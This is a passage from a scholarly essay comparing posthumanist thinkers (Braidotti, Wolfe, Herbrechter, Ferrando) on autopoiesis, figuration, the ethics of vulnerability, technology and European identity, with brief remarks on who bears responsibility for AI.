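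The complaint about language fits Lacan better than Wolfe. Wolfe treats language as one technique within a larger domain of meaning that animals share. He cites the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who joked that a girl who hears "I love you" will probably attend more to the speaker's gestures and tone than to his words. Derrida uses "writing" in a sense broad enough to include processes in the cell. Neither Wolfe nor Derrida thinks that everything is words, but Wolfe refuses to describe living matter without acknowledging that someone is describing it.

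Braidotti has a partial reply in her politics of location, which requires thinkers to say where they are speaking from. But she doesn't apply it to her claim that matter is one and organises itself, which she makes as if from no particular location. She and Wolfe do not seem to have debated this in print, so the contrast has to come from comparing their books.

### Herbrechter's objections

Herbrechter does address Braidotti by name. He first objects that she gives the posthuman "a more ontological role" than he does, because for her it is something people can actually be. He fairly states her reason, which is that people whom humanists never counted as fully human may already be posthuman, without any technology. But one writer uses the word for a projection, another for an excluded person and a third for an immortal machine, and Herbrechter calls the result a "conceptual mess".

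Braidotti can answer with a sentence he himself quotes from *Posthuman Knowledge*, in which she says that the posthuman functions "less as a substantive entity than as a figuration". She insists that figurations are maps of real positions, not metaphors, and that they are drawn by people who occupy those positions and want to change them.

This reply leads to Herbrechter's more serious objection, to the "politics of figuration" that he finds in Braidotti and in Donna Haraway, the American theorist who made the cyborg famous. In Braidotti's account the posthuman is both a record of what people are ceasing to be and the seed of what they are becoming. He thinks a figure that has already arrived and is still on its way works like a prophecy. He draws on the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg, who studied how people justify a political decision by presenting it as the repetition of an earlier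 one. The precedent spares them from deliberating and hides how arbitrary the choice was. In *(Un)Learning to Be Human* Herbrechter writes that "there are no posthumans" and argues that the figure of the posthuman lends authority to a political programme in the same way as such a precedent.

The objection is weaker against some of Braidotti's figures than against others. Dolly the sheep existed, so one can learn something about biotechnology by asking who made her, what for, and who stood to profit. The posthuman has no such history to check, and Braidotti's claim that "we" are becoming it is hard to test. Herbrechter's comparison is also loose, because Blumenberg was writing about past precedents, and people have more room to argue about a hoped-for future. Herbrechter says only that it might be preferable to resist figures, "if that were possible", and does not claim that anyone can do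 without them.

He also thinks that feminist new materialists, Braidotti among them, confuse individuality with individualism. Individualism is a doctrine about autonomy and personal freedom, which he is willing to criticise. By individuality he means the fact that a body is to some extent separate from its surroundings and experiences its life as its own. He borrows the term "singularity" for this from the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy and extends it to every animal capable of experience. A singular being always depends on others, for food among other things, but remains distinct from them.

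Braidotti's text supports both sides. She describes her ethics as a claim to community by "singular subjects", and she wants a subject who is "grounded and accountable". Yet in her chapter on death, which Ağın Dönmez quotes at length, she says that humans truly yearn to disappear into the flow of becoming, and that they must first lose the individual self. Herbrechter's criticism is fair to that passage. Braidotti needs the distinction he offers, because a person who has dissolved into the cosmos can't answer for Europe's past.

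### Autopoiesis in four versions

The difference in method is clearest in how each writer uses autopoiesis. Maturana and Varela, who developed the concept in Chile in the early 1970s, defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components. These components keep regenerating the network and mark it off as a unit in space. In a cell, the model case, chemical reactions build a membrane, and the membrane holds the molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue. Something outside can trigger a change in the cell, but the cell's own organisation determines what the change will be.

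Maturana and Varela, who invented the concept of autopoiesis, added that every statement about a cell is made by an observer. In their view, even "information" and "code" belong to the observer's description and play no part in how the cell works. This is a difficulty for Braidotti. To show that matter is intelligent, she relies on both self-organisation and genetic codes, two ideas that Maturana and Varela kept apart.

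Hayles gives the theory a chapter in *How We Became Posthuman*. She admires it for not treating information as something that flows from place to place, but its closure worries her. If every process in a system serves to maintain the system's organisation, it is hard to explain evolution, in which the organisation itself changes. She also suspects that such a self-contained organism preserves some of the autonomy of the liberal individual. Her history shows the theory's drawbacks but leaves open whether the theory is true of cells.

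Luhmann kept the closure but dropped the requirement that the system be alive. Thoughts lead to further thoughts and communications to further communications, so a mind and a society each produce themselves out of their own elements. Bruce Clarke, another literary scholar who works with systems theory, locates Luhmann's posthumanist turn in this step of "positing nonliving autopoietic systems". It gives Wolfe a theory of meaning that he can apply to almost anything and in which human consciousness has no special place. He applies it, for instance, to the plan by the architect Rem Koolhaas and the designer Bruce Mau that won the competition for Downsview Park in Toronto in 2000. They fixed very little in advance so that the park could adapt to its surroundings over time.

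Cecchetto points out that the attempt to carry out the plan caused economic and political upheaval, and he wonders whether Wolfe leaves anyone room to argue for a simple park. He thinks this trouble makes Wolfe's questions more pressing. Geroux (2013), in *Posthumanism*, is less satisfied. He asks who is acting in such a theory, and how a theorist so interested in the way systems maintain themselves could explain the wish to smash one. Wolfe also no longer has a physical test for where a system ends. A cell's edge is visible under a microscope, but a communication has no membrane, and it doesn't produce the next communication the way a cell makes its parts. Varela himself doubted for such reasons that autopoiesis applied to societies.

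Braidotti, by contrast, keeps the material process and drops both the closure and the observer. She follows Guattari in extending the term autopoiesis to machines, and she also extends it to the self, calling subjectivity "a process of auto-poiesis or self-styling" in which people negotiate with the norms around them. This gives her one vocabulary for cells, people and machines, and an ethics that rests on their dependence on one another. But self-styling involves being able to choose another style, which a cell building its membrane cannot do. Braidotti also credits Maturana and Varela with inspiring an ethics of "codetermination between self and other". They did hold that an organism and its surroundings change together over time, but they also thought that closure made the organism alive, and she leaves that out.

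### Whether critics of humanism need a theory of life

Wolfe takes up the original theory's account of the observer and Braidotti its account of living matter, and their choices reflect a disagreement about what criticism requires. Braidotti thinks that people who have learned only what is wrong with "Man" have little reason to act and little to hope for. She thinks a life shared with other beings would give them both a reason and some hope. Wolfe and Herbrechter have reason to be wary of this, because anyone who defines life draws a new boundary, as those who defined "Man" did, and may forget having drawn it.

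In practice, both Wolfe and Herbrechter rely on biology. Wolfe describes humans as products of evolution whose animal inheritance shapes their emotions and wants. Herbrechter bases solidarity between species on what living bodies share, above all their mortality. Even in *(Un)Learning to Be Human*, after advising his readers to resist figures, he turns to the Italian philosopher Roberto Marchesini, who argues that early humans learned to survive by watching and imitating animals. That is a positive account of how people came to be what they are, and archaeologists could find evidence against it.

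Critics of humanism do, then, need some claims about living things, but ordinary biological claims, open to correction, seem to be enough. It is much less clear that they need to posit a single self-expressing substance. Deconstruction is also incomplete, because a reader who has learned that the line between human and animal is unstable still doesn't know whom to protect. She can't learn this from Braidotti's idea of impersonal life either. In his later book *Before the Law*, Wolfe raises this problem against the Italian philosopher Roberto Esposito, who also wants a politics that affirms life as such. If all life has equal value, so do the microbes that cause cholera.

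## Ferrando, and the political disagreements among the five

Of the other four writers, Francesca Ferrando is the closest to Braidotti, who once supervised Ferrando's research. Braidotti also wrote the preface to Ferrando's *Philosophical Posthumanism* (2019) and edits the series in which it appeared.

Ferrando divides posthumanism into three layers. Post-humanism, with a hyphen, is the view that human experience is plural, so no one group can stand for everybody. Post-anthropocentrism moves humans out of the centre in relation to other beings. Braidotti had already joined these two, and Talovic points out in *Towards the Posthuman Here and Now* that Ferrando added the third, post-dualism. Post-dualism is the attempt to undo the habit of sorting the world into rigid pairs and ranking one side above the other.

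Braidotti's monism already rules out a split between mind and matter, but Ferrando's third layer adds to it by addressing the habit of dividing "us" from "them". Monism is a doctrine about what exists, and a person can accept it and keep the habit, as Spinoza's low view of animals shows. Someone today could give up racism, and then the belief that animals are inferior, and still treat robots as the new outsiders. Ferrando also describes being human as a process, "humanizing", in which people take on or refuse the norms of what counts as human. If so, people learn the habit as they grow up, and adopting a better metaphysics won't undo it by itself.

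Ferrando calls the result a "philosophy of mediation", which relates opposed positions to one another instead of trying to defeat one of them. For example, Ferrando warns that transhumanism could justify new social inequalities, but also says that its reflection on technology "should be cherished". Braidotti is rarely so generous to transhumanists, but the two agree that technology can't be the whole subject. In a 2013 article comparing posthumanism with neighbouring movements, Ferrando argued that much of the world's population is still occupied with survival, so a vision of the future built on technology alone would be classist.

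Ferrando also looks beyond Europe. Ferrando directs post-dualism against rigid oppositions, not against the shifting duality of yin and yang in Taoism. In a 2016 essay, Ferrando also looked for older roots of the posthuman in spiritual traditions. But the 2019 book concentrates on Western philosophy, as Ferrando admits in a passage that Kilbourn quotes in *Francesca Ferrando, Philosophical Posthumanism*.

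In *The Art of Being Posthuman* (2023), Ferrando turns to posthumanism as a way of living that people can take up now, without implants. Herbrechter doubts that critical posthumanism can become "a political programme or a lifestyle guide", because its main ideas can support several different political positions. An environmentalist who gives up anthropocentrism may conclude that people should leave more of the planet alone, while an "eco-modernist" may conclude that no untouched nature is left to protect and that people should manage the planet more boldly.

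Thomas, in *Francesca Ferrando, ‘Philosophical Posthumanism’*, raises a different objection, that mediation is too passive a response to the slavery and genocide Ferrando writes about. He also thinks blurring the lines between life and death, or between living and artificial things, is dangerous, because people need these distinctions to make ethical judgements. His example is Ferrando's suggestion that if people stop thinking in dualisms, advanced AI will not learn to discriminate against humans. Thomas calls this close to simplistic, and he is right that a machine could harm people without any prejudice against them.

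Steinbuch's account of mediation in *Francesca Ferrando. Philosophical Posthumanism* (2020) answers part of Thomas's complaint, though he was not replying to it. He explains mediation through the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who described the other person as absolutely other to stop people from treating others as versions of themselves. For Ferrando, this still leaves two sides facing each other. In mediation, others keep what is particular to them, but within a relationship. Ferrando therefore denies absolute separation, not difference as such. The account doesn't establish which differences should count when someone has to decide whether to kill an animal or switch off a machine.

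### Shared projects or shared vulnerability

Braidotti and Wolfe both want people to treat other beings better, but they disagree about why. Braidotti bases ethics on "joint projects and activities" rather than "shared vulnerability". She accepts that humans and other species face common threats, and she calls a bond between them necessary. But she worries about bonds that come from fear, because people who expect a catastrophe want to survive it more than they want to change anything. She notes that a humanity united by danger also produces xenophobia, and she suspects that people who feel for animals in this mood are passing on their own anxiety about the future.

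Her alternative is Spinozist. Spinoza held that joy goes with an increase in one's power to act and sadness with a decrease, so the aim of an ethics in his spirit is to find relationships that allow those in them to do more. By Braidotti's criteria, projects should be collective and not for profit, and participants should accept their dependence on others and try out possibilities that nobody has yet realised. She calls the limits to how much a body can take "thresholds of sustainability". But she insists that all this is a framework for experiment and not a set of moral commands.

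Wolfe starts from the vulnerability of living beings. In "Flesh and Finitude", a chapter of *What Is Posthumanism?*, he takes up Derrida's reading of the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that the question about animals is not whether they can reason or talk but whether they can suffer. Derrida remarks that being able to suffer is a strange sort of ability, since it amounts to being unable to escape something. If moral standing depends on a power such as reason, some beings have less of that power than others and somebody has to decide how much is enough, whereas no being has to meet a standard to be vulnerable.

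Wolfe adds a further kind of finitude, which Bruni (2013) also describes in *Cary Wolfe, Before the Law*. Language existed before any of its speakers, and they do not fully control it, so humans can't claim it as a possession that raises them above animals.

A hen in a battery cage is a hard case for Braidotti because it shares no project with the farmer, or really with the campaigners who want to free it. Wolfe can explain why the hen matters. Braidotti does write of an "ethical imperative" to answer for the well-being of manufactured animals, but her reason seems to be what people have done to them, which again relies on their vulnerability. She is more convincing on motivation. A campaigner who thinks only about suffering may well give up, and Braidotti can explain why people carry on when they are building something together. She could keep that explanation and still use vulnerability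 to decide who counts.

Shared mortality doesn't settle it either, because sunflowers and bacteria also die. In *Before the Law*, Wolfe (2013) asks why people give some animals unprecedented care and treat others with extreme brutality. Bruni reports Wolfe's opening examples: in 2008 a committee of the Spanish parliament backed basic rights for great apes, and the year before, the US Department of Agriculture put the number of animals killed for food in the United States at about nine billion. Wolfe connects the two through biopolitics, Foucault's term for government that works by managing life, and argues that the law has to draw a line between those it protects and those it doesn't.

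Wolfe is criticizing Roberto Esposito's "affirmative biopolitics". Campbell (2014), in *Bíos, Immunity, Life*, explains that Esposito traces modern politics to a kind of immunity. In Hobbes and Locke, sovereignty, property and liberty protect people from one another much as an immune system protects a body. Esposito thinks such protection can turn murderous, as it did under the Nazis, and he looks for a politics that affirms life instead. Wolfe draws on Derrida to reply that hospitality must have limits, because a host who lets in everyone on any terms soon has no shelter to offer. He calls it a "cop out" to ignore the difference between a bonobo and a sunflower. He argues that people have to choose whom to protect, and since they can't choose everyone, they will later find that they were wrong about someone.

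The criticism also bears on Braidotti, who, like Esposito, draws on Spinoza and Deleuze and values impersonal life, or zoe, in itself. She has some defence, since her idea of equality allows for unequal powers, and she could add that cholera destroys much of what its victims are able to do. But an antibiotic does the same to the bacterium, so she would still have to say whose capacities matter more. She resists this, writing that the ground between humans and animals "has to remain normatively neutral" so that new relationships can develop there. Her wish to keep out old rankings is understandable, but a doctor treating cholera has to favour the patient over the bacterium.

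Wolfe's answer also has a weakness. In the *Preface for Plant Theory*, the literary theorist Jeffrey Nealon complains that Wolfe dismisses the claims of plants just as others used to dismiss those of animals. Wolfe could reply that a bonobo is somebody who can be harmed, while a sunflower, as far as anyone knows, is not. That is a reason to treat them differently, though new evidence about plants could overturn it. Relying on it would also make Wolfe's position depend more on facts about sentience than his general talk of finitude suggests.

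The two approaches would also lead to different judgments about meat grown from cells. Wolfe finds it odd that many leading advocates of sustainable farming oppose such meat. He suspects that they see the sacrifice of an animal as part of what defines meat. From the standpoint of vulnerability, meat that requires no slaughter is plainly an improvement. Braidotti would have to ask who owned the cells, because one of her main complaints about biotechnology firms is that they trade in living matter.

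### Technology and its owners

Braidotti calls herself "rather technophilic" and defends what is liberating in new technologies against those who would tie them to profit. She regards technology as normatively neutral, so she can welcome a device while condemning the people who use it. She argues that banks of genetic, neural and media data about individuals are now the real capital, and that DNA tests and iris scans are tools of surveillance. She also describes the American drone that took part in the 2011 attack on Muammar Gaddafi's convoy. Its operator sat at a base outside Las Vegas, and she wonders whether "pilot" is still the right word for him. In a podcast episode that Mackereth summarises in *Rosi Braidotti on the Posthuman (Part 1!)*, she warns that people who colonise space may repeat the worst features of capitalism on Earth.

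Herbrechter is more guarded. He recommends "technoscepticism", which he distinguishes from technophobia, and denies that technology was ever "intrinsically benign". In his view there is no technology in general, only particular technologies, each an attempt to solve a perceived problem. Each can be remedy or poison, as a drug can, so they have to be examined case by case. For example, engineers with good intentions could try to cool the planet and make things worse, since nobody knows what the side effects would be. Braidotti's contrast between good uses and profitable ones does not cover this danger, because a publicly owned scheme could go wrong in the same way.

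Herbrechter also thinks posthumanists have scored "a bit of an own goal" by stressing that technology made humans what they are, because a transhumanist can agree and conclude that there is no reason to resist more technology. He even imagines "a Deleuzian form of transhumanism". He does not name Braidotti here, though she is the obvious Deleuzian in the field. She could answer that she does not want to leave the body behind and that her experiments are not commercial. But her enthusiasm for "becoming-machine" leaves her with less to say about when people should refuse a technology.

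Herbrechter thinks the danger of AI lies with the people and companies that want it to take on a life of its own because they find this "desirable, profitable or just 'cool'". He wants AI to assist people, not replace them, and fears that people give up a piece of themselves each time they accept that it does something better. He also calls AI still "pretty 'stupid' in many respects", a judgement that newer systems could make outdated. His criticism of these people and companies doesn't depend on that judgement, and would become more urgent if AI became more capable. But more capable systems could undermine his prediction that AI is unlikely ever to replace people unless they let it.

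Blaming the owners may also not be enough, because a system can behave in ways they never wanted. In *When We Became Posthuman*, an interview in Right Click Save, Hayles calls it "a disastrous mistake" to think that only human agency is at work in cognitive assemblages, her term for groupings of people and other cognizers that can include AI. If she is right, a regulator has to examine the systems as well as the companies, though the companies would still be responsible for the results.

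Braidotti agrees with Herbrechter about the owners of AI models, but none of the main titles listed in *Rosi Braidotti today* (2026), on her website, is specifically about AI. Her recent writing has turned to Europe instead. Her general position would lead her to ask who profits from the models and what people could do with them on other terms. That would be a more hopeful starting point than Herbrechter's, though both would hold much the same companies to account.

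### Who "we" are

Rosi Braidotti's new book, according to her website (2026), is titled *Post-Nationalism, the Unfinished Project of the European Union*. The idea goes back at least to *The Posthuman*, where she calls for a "becoming-nomad of Europe". She takes the phrase from Deleuze and Guattari, for whom a majority is whoever serves as the standard, however few they are. To become minoritarian is to give up that position. Braidotti therefore thinks Europeans have to change, by dropping the belief that they have a mission to the rest of the world and by loosening their attachment to nations. She does not think it is enough for migrants to adapt to Europe, or even for Europeans to tolerate them. She wants to go further than the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose hopes for a post-national Europe she describes as social democratic.

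According to the description in the Berggruen Institute's *Collana dei Tre Oci*, Braidotti argues that people need to become European just as they once became French, Italian or German. This is hard to reconcile with her nomadism. People became French through schools, conscription and a common language, which produced the kind of fixed identity she wants people to loosen. Perhaps she means only that people made these identities and can therefore make others. But a European Union with a strong identity would still have a border, and she counts the treatment of refugees among Europe's worst failures.

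In *The (European) Posthuman Predicament*, the Italian media theorist Terranova (2014) notes that much of *The Posthuman* concerns Europe, its universities and its crisis of confidence. She admires the book and thinks this focus suits an author who believes in speaking from her own position. But she doubts that Europe can claim to lead the way to an ecological posthumanism, and asks what an African, Indian or Japanese version would change. She also questions whether vitalist monism should be the foundation for everyone, when phenomenologists, historical materialists and others start from different accounts of reality.

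Braidotti does draw on writers from outside Europe, such as Fanon, Césaire and Chakrabarty, but mostly as critics of Europe, so her argument remains centred on Europe. Ferrando's interest in other traditions partly answers Terranova's point, but Steinbuch suggests that much remains to be done. He claims that patriarchy works mainly through intimidation in the West but through face and the shame of disobedience in China, and that a critique of "the human" should therefore take a different form there. He gives no evidence for these sweeping generalisations. But if a society does keep people subordinate chiefly through their ties to others, it is not obvious that Braidotti's remedy for humanism, a self made of relationships, would make them any freer.

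Braidotti qualifies her own use of "we". During the Covid-19 pandemic she published an article titled "We are in this together, but we are not one and the same". The Harvard Graduate School of Design reports her view that people on the margins and people in power have to work together if humanity is to survive. This "we" has to be built, and she doesn't say what the people on the margins should do if those in power decline to join.

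Wolfe's "we" includes people whether or not they agree to be part of it. He writes that "we are all, after all, potentially animals before the law", because those who decide which lives the law protects can move the line, and have often moved it to exclude other human beings. This explains what happens to a refugee at a closed border better than an appeal to joint projects does. But it puts everyone, including the border guard, in the same position. Braidotti's politics of location is more useful for working out who owes the refugee something, because she asks Europeans to answer for what Europe has done.
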